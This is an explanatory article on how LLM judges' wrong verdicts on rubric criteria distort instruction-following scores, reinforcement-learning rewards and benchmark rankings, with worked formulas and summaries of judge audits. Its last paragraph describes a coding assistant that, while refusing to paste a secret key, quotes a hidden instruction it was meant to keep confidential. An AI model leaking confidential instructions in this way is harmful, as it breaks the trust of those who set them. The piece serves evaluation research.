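# How errors in LLM judges' rubric verdicts carry into instruction-following scores, model training and benchmark rankings

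## From a rubric to a score, a reward and a ranking

Rubric-based evaluation grades a large language model's responses to instructions that have no single correct answer. A person or machine splits each instruction into separate yes/no requirements. A second language model judges whether the response meets each one, and a formula turns these verdicts into a score. Benchmark designers use the scores to compare models. Developers also use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces responses and shifts toward the kind that earned higher rewards.

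Some of the yes/no answers are wrong, and you can't tell from the final number. Finding out how these errors affect scores, rankings and trained models requires empirical evidence and consistently defined terms.

Each single requirement is a *criterion*. The full set for one instruction, with any weights, is the *rubric*. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), gives a definition close to this one. Many papers call the single item "a rubric", so a benchmark described as having 4,000 rubrics may contain only 200 tasks. The model that checks responses is the *judge* (often "verifier" in papers on training), and its yes or no on one criterion for one response is a *verdict*. To check a verdict, researchers compare it with a *reference label*, an answer they treat as correct because it comes from human annotators, code or a panel of stronger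 models.

### One email, six verdicts

Suppose a landlord asks a model to write an email to tenants about Thursday's water shut-off. The email must stay under 120 words, give the hours (9 am to 1 pm), advise people to fill a jug beforehand, apologise, leave out the repair cost, and put the landlord's phone number on the last line. The model's 104-word email meets the first five requirements, but it gives the phone number in the second sentence and ends with the landlord's name. The judge still marks the phone-number criterion as met.

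| Criterion | Reference label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Under 120 words | met | yes |
| Gives both hours | met | yes |
| Advises filling a jug | met | yes |
| Apologises | met | yes |
| Leaves out the cost | met | yes |
| Phone number on the last line | unmet | yes |

The last verdict is a *false positive*, because the judge marked an unmet criterion as met. A *false negative* is the opposite mistake, in which the judge marks a met criterion as unmet.

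### Three formulas

The simplest formula takes the share of criteria that the judge credits. Write v for a verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and n for the number of criteria:

fraction-satisfied score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The email gets 6/6, or 1.00. Correct verdicts would have given it 5/6, about 0.83.

In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced a version of this score with GPT-4 as the judge. They grade strictly. For example, the criterion "each review is one sentence long" fails if even one of ten hotel reviews is longer. They add up the credited criteria across all 500 instructions and divide by the total, 2,250, rather than averaging a separate score for each instruction, so instructions with long rubrics count for more. The benchmark's hard set contains 248 of the instructions but 1,560 of the criteria, which gives it 69% of the weight in the score.

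More recent benchmarks tend to add weights. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIFESEARCH*, test research agents, systems that search the web over many steps and then write a report. Their benchmark has 203 tasks and 4,014 criteria, and annotators gave each criterion a weight w between 0 and 1:

weighted score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

They average the task scores with equal importance, so a long rubric has no more pull on the benchmark result than a short one.

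A stricter formula gives credit only for a perfect response:

all-or-nothing score = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Here the misplaced phone number matters more. The email scores 1 and should score 0.

The choice between the two formulas changes the published score even when every verdict stays the same. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, an early benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements, such as word counts and keywords, are checked by a program instead of a language-model judge. GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the individual requirements but satisfied all of them on 76.89% of the prompts. For PaLM 2 S, the two figures were 55.76% and 43.07%.

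Checking requirements with code also produces errors. One IFEval requirement is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, a plain text match fails because of the formatting marks, which gives a false negative. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a second, looser accuracy, for which the program also checks versions of the response with the formatting marks, the first line or the last line removed. They warn that this creates false positives, since a response that exceeds its word limit may pass once a line is removed.

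The all-or-nothing score is still used for harder material. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 1,645 prompts written by human experts, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. The prompts have between six and ten criteria each on average, depending on the category. One example asks for a list of hikes in the Ozarks and has seven criteria. The response meets six but fails the seventh because its trail names are in bold without the required italics and underlining. It therefore scores 0, although its fraction-satisfied score would be 0.86.

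Neither formula has a way to charge for things a response should not contain. HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians, does this with negative criteria: each describes a fault and carries negative points. The score is

(points of all credited criteria, positive and negative) / (sum of the positive points)

The documentation for Inspect Evals' open-source implementation of *HealthBench* gives an example in which a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles asks about starting insulin. Four positive criteria are worth 5, 7, 6 and 4 points. Two negative criteria subtract 8 points for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. The judge finds that the response meets all four positive criteria and has neither fault, so it scores 22/22. If the judge had wrongly found invented clinical information, the score would have been 14/22, or 0.64. So a false positive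 lowers the score when the criterion describes a fault and raises it otherwise. A response that met no positive criteria and had both faults would score −10/22. HealthBench allows negative scores for single responses and clips only the benchmark average to the range from 0 to 1.

The landlord's rubric fits this scheme if "leaves out the cost" is changed to "mentions the cost", worth −6 points. If the other five criteria are worth 3, 8, 4, 4 and 5 points, in the order of the table, the email scores 24/24 when it should score 19/24, or about 0.79.

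*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applies the HealthBench formula to questions in law and finance, with weights from −10 to 10. It also proposes a variant that rescales each score so that the worst possible response gets 0, because the original formula is sensitive to phrasing. Changing a criterion from "avoids the problem" to "has the problem" lowers the average score, although the responses are the same. HealthBench itself remains in use. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) uses it to measure the medical ability of fine-tuned models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

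### Where the number goes

The landlord's email is one response to one prompt. A benchmark averages its score with those of the same model's responses to hundreds or thousands of other prompts to get the model's result. He et al., for instance, report the percentage of prompts in each of three categories for which the response meets every criterion, then average the three percentages.

A ranking orders models by those averages, so it depends on the differences between them, some of which are tiny. On LifeSearch, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 63.4% and Claude Opus 5 follows with 56.1%. Hy4 Preview and GLM-5.3, in third and fourth place, are 0.54 points apart, less than the spread between repeated runs of either agent. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched human labels on 84.25% of the 402 criteria Wang and colleagues used to select it, so roughly one verdict in six was wrong.

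A 16% error rate does not by itself show that the half-point gap is unreliable, because the ranking stays the same if wrong verdicts help and hurt all 12 agents equally. Wang and colleagues had annotators rank the reports of seven agents on 30 tasks. The annotators' order was close to the rubric-based one, with a Kendall's τ of 0.81 (1 would mean identical order). Hy4 Preview and GLM-5.3 were not among the seven, so the half-point gap between them remains untested.

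The third use is training. He et al. use the all-or-nothing score as the reward for a Llama 4 Maverick model, with a fine-tuned copy of the same model as the judge. The model being trained is called the *policy*. Some methods, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compare a response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four emails for the landlord and only the faulty one gets a 1. Training then pushes the policy toward putting phone numbers in the second sentence, whereas on a benchmark the same false positive would only have made the model's score wrong.

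The formula also matters for training. The starting model scored 51.4 on AdvancedIF. Training with the all-or-nothing reward raised this to 58.1, and training with the fraction-satisfied reward raised it to 53.6. For an equal mix of the two rewards, He and colleagues report an average of 55.7, but the three category scores beside it average 52.8. They acknowledge that AdvancedIF is itself an all-or-nothing benchmark, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. They also suggest, but did not test, that the fraction-satisfied reward may let in more noise from imperfect verdicts.

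### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose 50 models answer the landlord. That makes 300 verdicts, and a careful human supplies a reference label for each.

| | Criterion met | Criterion unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 216 | 24 | 240 |
| Judge: no | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 240 | 60 | 300 |

There are 24 false positives and 24 false negatives. The judge is right 252 times out of 300, an accuracy of 84%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a judge with no ability at all, answering yes every time, would reach 80%, because most criteria are met. The usual measures deal with this in different ways:

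- *Sensitivity* is the share of met criteria that the judge credits: 216/240, or 90%.
- *Specificity* is the share of unmet criteria that it rejects: 36/60, or 60%.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 75%. The always-yes judge gets 50%, the level of chance.
- *Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.5. A perfect judge has 1, and a judge whose verdicts carry no information has 0.
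- *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Judge and human each answer yes 80% of the time, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the verdicts. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Kappa and J coincide here because the judge answers yes as often as the human does. They generally differ, and kappa also changes with the share of criteria that responses meet, even when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. Plain accuracy has the further weakness of hiding the direction of the mistakes. Wang and colleagues compare candidate judges by accuracy, consistency across repeated runs and the accuracy of a majority vote. Readers can't tell from these figures whether the chosen judge is too generous or too harsh.

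Even the full table doesn't show what the wrong verdicts have in common, so two judges can have the same 300 counts but make different kinds of errors. An error is *random* if, given the true label, it is unrelated to anything in the response, and *systematic* if it depends on some property of the response, the criterion or the model that wrote the response. For example, a judge errs at random if it overlooks one misplaced phone number in three, whichever email it is in. If it overlooks them mainly in long emails, its errors are systematic and benefit models that write long emails.

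### Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

No criterion in the landlord's rubric checks the day of the shut-off, so an email that wrongly announced it for Friday could score 6/6 with every verdict correct. This error is in the rubric, so a better judge would not fix it.

Rubric errors are common. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate rubrics from five sources and sorted the faults into eight types, including subjective wording, bundled criteria, missing criteria and requirements that are too rigid or aim at the wrong thing. The experts found rigid or misdirected requirements in 63% of the human-written rubrics and 20% of the machine-written ones, and subjective wording in 53% and 87%. Qi and colleagues point out that later results, such as the outcome of a training run, depend on both the quality of the rubric and the behaviour of the judge, so a disappointing result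 alone cannot show which of them failed.

The quality of the rubrics and the quality of the judging need separate measurements. For PRBench, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the rubric criteria as valid. The verdicts of its judge, o4-mini, agreed with expert verdicts at an average kappa of 0.603, close to the 0.589 between two experts.

That last figure shows where the distinction becomes unclear. If two careful readers disagree about whether "we regret any inconvenience" counts as an apology, the criterion is vague, and calling either verdict an error is arbitrary. Counting wrong verdicts therefore requires criteria clear enough to have a right answer. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,486 verdict tasks for testing judges, deals with this by removing disputed cases. If four models still disagree about a verdict after a second look, two stronger models review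 their reasoning, and the case stays only if those two agree.

In the same March 2026 paper, Pan and colleagues write that mistakes on single criteria "may propagate through score aggregation and bias subsequent applications", including model training and benchmark scoring. Their experiments compare verdicts with reference labels, and GPT-4o came out barely above chance on the harder cases. The paper does not test how wrong verdicts affect a leaderboard or a training run. That would require scoring the same responses again with other judges, or training models on rewards that contain known errors.

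## What wrong verdicts do to a score: the arithmetic

Some effects of wrong verdicts follow from the judge's error rates alone and can be calculated without re-scoring any responses. Suppose a benchmark reports the fraction-satisfied score, and model A truly meets 80% of the criteria while model B meets 78%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 credits 95% of the met criteria and wrongly credits 20% of the unmet ones. Its J is 0.75.

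Suppose models A and B are each judged on 1,000 criteria. A meets 800 and fails 200. The judge credits 760 of the met criteria and 40 of the failed ones, so A scores 800, or 80.0%. B meets 780 and fails 220. The judge credits 741 of the met criteria and 44 of the failed ones, so B scores 785, or 78.5%.

### The observed score

The same sum works for any model. Write θ for the true share of criteria met and p for the share the judge credits on average:

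p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the credit a model earns and the second is the credit it gets from false positives. Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive this relation from the law of total probability in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the same relation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Both groups build on older work in epidemiology, where imperfect screening tests distort estimates of how common a disease is.

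The formula assumes only that every criterion has a right answer and that the two error rates are the judge's averages over the responses of the model being scored. The errors don't have to be independent. If they cluster in the same responses, the score varies more from sample to sample, but its expected value stays the same.

### Scores move towards a fixed point

A's score is exactly right, although the judge got 80 of its 1,000 verdicts wrong. The 40 met criteria it denied happen to cancel the 40 unmet ones it credited. With this judge, that happens only for a model whose true rate is 80%. In general the two kinds of mistake cancel at

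fixed point = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

which here is 0.20/0.25. The judge overrates every model below the fixed point and underrates every model above it.

| True share of criteria met | Average score from this judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 65.0% |
| 78% | 78.5% |
| 80% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 95.0% |

Even if the errors behind this table are all random, the 40% model still scores 50%. Averaging over many verdicts reduces the scatter from random errors, but the average is still wrong unless there happen to be as many false positives as false negatives.

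The fixed point depends on which mistake the judge makes more often. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured a case where one mistake was much more common than the other. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-criterion checklist, so the correct verdict on every criterion was known in advance. Many of the claims that an answer lacked were replaced with a decoy, a sentence on the same sub-topic that said something else. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. It accepted 10.4% of the unmet criteria and rejected 0.1% of the met ones.

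At those rates, the fixed point is about 99%, so this judge would overstate almost any model's score. Only 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong, but nearly all the errors were in the answer's favor, and the average answer got credit for 0.46 criteria too many out of ten. Zhu notes that more responses reach a given pass mark on such scores than on the true labels.

### Gaps shrink

Subtracting B's formula from A's removes the constant term:

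p(A) − p(B) = J × [θ(A) − θ(B)]

The true gap of 2 points becomes 1.5. This requires a much stronger assumption than before, that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models. If that holds and J is positive, the models stay in the correct order, however many there are. At J = 0 all models get the same average score, and below 0 the ranking is reversed.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge as a linear filter and argues that J is therefore the right measure for choosing one. Its example compares two judges that look for safety violations, which occur in 8.3% of the responses. The first has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%, and the second has 57% and 92%. The second has the higher plain accuracy, 90% against 85%, because most responses contain no violation. But it would shrink a 10-point difference between two models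 to 4.9 points, while the first would shrink it to 6.1.

They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best one for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest plain accuracy. Each simulated judge had the same error rates for every model, which is the favourable case.

J is twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. Pan and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 84.4% for GPT-4o on their easier cases and 56.0% on their harder ones, so J is about 0.69 and 0.12. A true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.9 points on criteria like the easier ones and 1.2 points on criteria like the harder ones. Pan and colleagues kept only criteria on which four models initially disagreed, so GPT-4o's J over a whole benchmark is probably higher than either figure.

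Judge errors shrink the gap between two models' scores, which makes it harder to tell from chance. If all verdicts were independent, a perfect judge would need about 3,200 verdicts per model for the 2-point gap between A and B to reach the usual 95% threshold, and the judge in the example would need about 5,600. The number grows roughly with 1/J², so a judge with J = 0.5 would need about four times as many verdicts as a perfect one. Dividing the observed gap by J corrects its size but doesn't recover the lost precision, and it requires labelled data (see the section on correcting scores). J also matters when verdicts are used as a training reward.

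### When B overtakes A

Now suppose the judge becomes more lenient towards B alone. Its sensitivity stays at 0.95 for both models and its false-positive rate for A stays at 20%, so A still scores 80.0%. B's score is 0.741 + 0.22 × (false-positive rate for B).

| False-positive rate for B | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.5% | A |
| 25% | 79.6% | A |
| 26.8% | 80.0% | tie |
| 30% | 80.7% | B |

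Once the rate passes about 27%, the worse model leads.

This can happen even if the judge doesn't favour B. Suppose it wrongly passes 10% of failed formatting requirements and 30% of failed tone requirements, for both A and B. If A's failures are split evenly between formatting and tone, its false-positive rate is 20%, and if all of B's failures are in tone, B's rate is 30%. Such differences are plausible because the accuracy of verdicts varies with the kind of instruction. Pan and colleagues found that, on the harder cases, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 68.0% for instructions with a compositional structure and 48.5% for those that mainly impose constraints.

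The general condition compares two quantities. Suppose B is truly worse than A, and write FPR for the false-positive rate, which is 1 − specificity. B overtakes A when

[sensitivity(B) − sensitivity(A)] × θ(B) + [FPR(B) − FPR(A)] × [1 − θ(B)] > J(A) × [θ(A) − θ(B)]

The left side is the extra credit B receives because the judge's error rates differ between the models. The right side is the true gap after shrinkage. At a false-positive rate of 30%, B gains 0.10 × 0.22, or 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.5 points it needs.

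Sensitivity affects the score more here, because B meets far more criteria than it fails. Raising sensitivity from 95% to just under 97% for B alone would also bring B's score level with A's. On a nearly solved benchmark, a small difference in how often the judge denies met criteria can therefore matter more than a large difference in how often it credits unmet ones.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) derives an equivalent condition for companies that use a judge to decide whether a new version of a product is better than the old one. In one example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the new version raises the true pass rate by 2 points, to 65%. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version's responses, the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points.

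Schultzberg also proves that unequal error rates can move the observed gap by no more than the difference between A and B in sensitivity or in specificity, whichever is larger. So if neither rate differs by more than 3 points and J is 0.75, a true gap of more than 4 points cannot appear reversed.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found real data in which judges' verdicts reversed the ranking of two small models. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose answer key supplies the true labels. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from the models' responses and asked a judge whether the remaining reasoning led to the right answer. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was right on 76.6% of the questions and Qwen 2.5 7B on 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points. Gemma 3 instead trailed by 11.5 points with Gemma 4 31B as the judge and by 12.7 points with Mistral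 Large.

Nearly all of this came from sensitivity. Gemma 4 credited 97.5% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. It also credited a larger share of Gemma 3's wrong answers, which offset a little of the loss. With the measured error rates, the formula predicts that Gemma 3 will trail by about 12 points, close to the observed 11.5, even though Fiedler estimated the rates on a separate third of the questions.

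Some of those rejections may have been fair. Under the answer key, a right letter is correct even if the model's reasoning was bad, but Fiedler prompted the judge to fail inaccurate or insufficient reasoning. If Gemma 3 more often got the right letter for the wrong reason, the judge and the key were partly measuring different things. The judge also gave each response a single verdict instead of scoring it against a rubric. Still, the case shows that a judge's error rates on two models of similar ability can differ enough to reverse a 4.8-point lead.

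Unequal error rates can also make a judge's comparison of two models look more accurate than it is. In law, with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma 3 led by 2.5 points, almost exactly its true lead of 2.6. But the judge overrated both models by about 39 points, scoring them at 72.3% and 69.8% when their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. J was 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other. If both models had had the same error rates, with J at either value, the measured lead would have been less than half a point. The difference in error rates widened it to nearly the true lead, which Fiedler attributes to coincidence.

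### More prompts, same bias

A benchmark score depends partly on which prompts were sampled. For n independent verdicts, the variance of the observed score is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the judge's average score, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves the typical random deviation from p. Because p doesn't depend on n, adding prompts doesn't reduce the difference between p and θ.

In the earlier example where B has a false-positive rate of 30%, its average score is 0.7 points above A's. With 1,000 independent verdicts per model, A would still come out ahead by chance about 35% of the time. With 100,000 per model, that would almost never happen, so the larger benchmark would give the wrong order with a narrow confidence interval around the score difference.

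If the error rates are equal, extra prompts make A's smaller lead more likely to be visible, but they can't restore the true scores or the true gap.

### All-or-nothing scores

For the all-or-nothing score, we also have to assume that the judge's errors on the criteria of one response are independent. A response that meets all six of a prompt's criteria passes only if the judge credits all six, which has a probability of 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. A response that fails one of the six, such as the landlord's email with its misplaced phone number, passes if the judge credits the five met criteria and misses the failure, which has a probability of 0.95⁵ × 0.20, or 15.5%.

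For n criteria the two probabilities are sensitivityⁿ and sensitivityⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − specificity).

| Number of criteria | Perfect response passes | Response with one failure passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 17.1% |
| 6 | 73.5% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 12.6% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 7.5% |

Longer rubrics lower the pass rates of the perfect response and the near miss by the same proportion. The near miss always passes about 21% as often, because only one verdict separates the two. Checking the same requirement several times can guard against accepting a wrong answer in a way that adding criteria on other matters does not. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, a 2026 paper, considers k independent checks of one candidate answer that must all accept it. If a single check accepts a wrong answer with probability b, all k accept it with probability bᵏ, which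 quickly becomes tiny as k grows, unless the checks tend to make the same mistakes.

The table also provides a rough test of published scores. On AdvancedIF, an all-or-nothing benchmark, prompts with complex single-turn instructions have 7.44 criteria on average. If the judge had a sensitivity of 95% and its errors were independent, even a flawless model would score only about 68% on these prompts. He and colleagues report 86.9% for GPT-5. So either their judge credits at least about 98% of met criteria, or its false negatives cluster in a few responses so that fewer fail wrongly, and the published score alone isn't enough to tell which.

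If A and B meet each of six criteria independently of the others, A satisfies all six on 26.2% of prompts and B on 22.5%. The judge passes 26.2% and 23.4%, so the order holds and the gap shrinks, much as before. But equal error rates no longer guarantee the order. Imagine two other models:

- Model C is perfect on 50% of prompts and fails three of the six criteria on the rest.
- Model D is perfect on 45% of prompts and fails one criterion on the rest.

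C should win under all-or-nothing scoring, but the judge passes 37.1% of C's responses and 41.6% of D's. Its error rates on each criterion are the same for both models, but it passes 15.5% of responses with one failed criterion and only 0.7% of those with three, so D collects far more undeserved passes. The fraction-satisfied score would rank the two correctly, since D really is better by that measure, with 91% of criteria met against C's 75%.

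### The price of one wrong verdict

One wrong verdict can flip an all-or-nothing score, but it moves an unweighted fraction-satisfied score by only 1/n, or about 17 points for the landlord's six criteria. Rubrics for professional work and research are much longer. Akyürek and colleagues report that the median PRBench finance rubric has 16 criteria, so one error would move an equally weighted score by about 6 points. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests research agents with 20 to 43 criteria per prompt. At the average of about 26, one error would move an equally weighted score by about 4 points.

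When criteria are weighted, a wrong verdict on one of them changes the score by the absolute value of its weight divided by the sum of the positive weights. In the weighted version of the landlord's rubric, the positive weights add up to 24, so a wrong verdict on the word limit (3 points) moves the score by 12.5 points out of 100, and one on the hours of the shut-off (8 points) moves it by about 33. If the judge's error rates are the same for every criterion, the formula for p still holds, with θ now the weighted share of criteria met. If the judge errs more often on the heavily weighted criteria, unweighted accuracy understates the error in the score.

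Keeping all weights small limits the effect of a wrong verdict, but it weakens the rubric. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes measuring failure score retention, the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing exactly one criterion that experts consider essential. If the hours and the phone number are essential, and we ignore the penalty for simplicity, an email without the phone number (5 points) keeps 19/24 of the score, or 79%. A high value suggests that a serious failure lowers the score too little. Raising the criterion's weight fixes that, but it also increases the error from a wrong verdict on that criterion by the same amount.

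Negative criteria change the bias as well. Let P be the sum of the positive points and N the sum of the penalties, and assume that the judge's error rates are the same for faults as for merits. The average score is then

J × true score + (1 − specificity) × (1 − N/P)

Penalties offset part of the lift, because the score drops when the judge wrongly finds a fault. With the six-point penalty for mentioning the repair cost, the landlord's email has a true score of 0.79 and an average score of 0.74. Without the penalty, the average would be almost exactly right. The penalty also lowers the average for a flawless email from 0.95 to 0.90, because the judge may find a fault that isn't there.

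Penalties can also push a score below zero. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which tests models on Saudi dialect and culture, deliberately keeps negative scores for single prompts. So does *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how research agents revise their reports. Raising each negative prompt score to zero would add an upward bias. Suppose a response deserves exactly 0 and the judge's errors are equally likely to move it 10 points up or 10 points down. Without a floor, the average score is 0. With a floor at zero, the response scores either 10 or 0, so the average is 5.

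## How often judges are wrong: audits against reference labels

The arithmetic so far started from given values for a judge's sensitivity and specificity. Researchers measure these by auditing the judge on cases that already have reference labels. In audits published in 2026, judges scored anywhere from about chance to 95% balanced accuracy. That range comes partly from the quality of the judges and partly from which criteria the auditors picked and who labelled them.

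### RubricEval and its disputed cases

Pan and colleagues wanted to test judges on mistakes that models really make, so they paired unedited model responses with criteria from existing instruction-following benchmarks. They started with 4,273 instructions and 20,685 criteria from six benchmarks, including InFoBench and AdvancedIF. People had written or checked every criterion. The responses came from nine open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

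Labelling all of this by hand would have taken too long. Four models did most of the work instead: DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labelling had three stages:

1. Each of the four models judged a response against its whole rubric in one pass. Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The four models judged each remaining criterion again, on its own and with a written reason. If they now agreed, their answer became the label. These 2,034 cases form the Easy subset.
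3. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the written reasons for each case still in dispute and gave their own verdicts. If both agreed, their answer became the label. These 1,452 cases form the Hard subset. Pan and colleagues discarded the rest.

They published these balanced accuracies in March 2026:

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 84.4% | 56.0% |
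| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not tested | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |

A good result on Easy does not guarantee one on Hard. Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b were level on Easy, but from Easy to Hard, Qwen3-235B's score fell 26 points and gpt-oss-120b's fell 14.

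Pan and colleagues also sorted the criteria into 13 types and reported plain accuracy for four judges on each type, over both subsets. Seven of the types show how much the judges differ:

| Type of criterion | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of elements | 80.0% | 94.7% | 61.3% | 89.3% |
| Counts and lengths | 78.6% | 86.6% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| Format and structure | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
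| Tone | 79.4% | 87.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Consistency with earlier turns | 91.0% | 89.0% | 75.6% | 74.2% |
| Role or persona | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| Completing the task | 73.5% | 86.6% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| All 13 types | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

They name five types of criteria on which most judges do badly: format, role, task completion, staying on topic and general quality. They suggest that the last three lack clear-cut criteria, that persona cases are often borderline, and that a program may check format better than a language model can. The pattern holds only loosely. On each type, three of the four judges are less accurate than they are overall, sometimes by only a tenth of a point, and the exception is not always the same judge. The differences between judges are larger. GPT-4o was wrong on 39% of the ordering criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 5%. GPT-4o would therefore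 be a poor choice for checking the landlord's requirement that the phone number come last, which concerns format or order.

### What a Hard score measures

GPT-4o's 56% probably understates how often it is right on an ordinary benchmark, because both subsets contain only cases on which the labelling models disagreed. These 3,486 cases make up 17% of the criteria that Pan and colleagues started with. GPT-4o was wrong on about 29% of them, which is 5% of the original criteria. If it was also wrong on 3% of the other criteria, its error rate over the whole collection would be about 7%. The 3% is a guess based on a test in which the four models' unanimous verdicts matched human labels 96.6% of the time. It may be too low, because the other criteria include the cases that o3 and DeepSeek-R1 could not settle, which were probably the most difficult of all.

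The selection also puts some judges at a disadvantage. A case entered the Hard subset only if the four labelling models still disagreed, so at least one of them was wrong about it. Their average accuracy on those cases therefore could not have exceeded 75% at the time. The four included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and a close relative of DeepSeek V3.2; DeepSeek V3.2 itself scored 59.2%. Gemini 3 Pro did not have this disadvantage. On Easy cases, the selection favours the labelling models. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% on a sample of Easy cases, whose labels it had helped to set.

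o3 leads the Hard table with 84.8% as a judge working alone, but it also helped to decide the Hard labels. Every Hard label is a verdict o3 gave after reading the other models' reasons, so in the remaining cases it was contradicting its own earlier answers. DeepSeek-R1, the other arbiter, scored only 73.6%, so helping to set the labels did not guarantee a high score. But it could easily account for o3's lead of 1.8 points over Gemini 3 Pro. Cases with human labels give a cleaner figure for o3, which alone was right on 79.9% of the disputed ones.

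Two annotators checked 160 cases drawn from both subsets and agreed with the label on 85.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.70. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 79% to 90%. An earlier test on 506 cases with human labels suggested a higher rate. In that test, the second-stage method matched people on 96.6% of cases and the third-stage method on 85.4%, which would imply a match on about 92% of all labels. One possible reason for the difference is that half of the 506 cases contained responses that GPT-4.1 had edited to meet or break a criterion, and these may be easier to judge than natural failures. Pan and colleagues report only one agreement figure for the two subsets together, so if agreement on the Easy labels is well above 85%, agreement on the Hard labels must be lower than 85%.

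Label errors limit what a judge can score. If 85% of the Hard labels are right, met and unmet cases are equally common, and the label errors are unrelated to the judge's own, a judge that was always right would score 85%. Gemini 3 Pro's 83.0% would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 97%. It is doubtful that the errors are unrelated, because a judge may make the same mistakes as the labelling models, and it gets credit when it does. Near the top of the table, scores on the Hard subset therefore can't distinguish an excellent judge from one whose verdicts resemble o3's.

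### Long reports and coding sessions

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, avoided labels made by models. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, appeared in June and covers outputs much longer than a chat reply. It has 1,615 cases about research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 843 about coding agents. In the coding cases, the judge reads a record of everything the agent did, which averages 49,400 tokens.

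A hired team and an internal group each labelled all 2,458 cases independently. They agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa of 0.81, and Peng and colleagues settled the rest by going back to the evidence. Peng and colleagues had already removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check. For example, they removed a demand for "the most up-to-date information" if nothing specified a date or a source.

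One of their examples shows how a judge can misapply a criterion. A user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key from a file. The assistant refuses, but its refusal quotes a hidden instruction it was supposed to keep confidential. The criterion asks whether the assistant avoided quoting its hidden instructions. The judge answers yes because the assistant kept the key secret.

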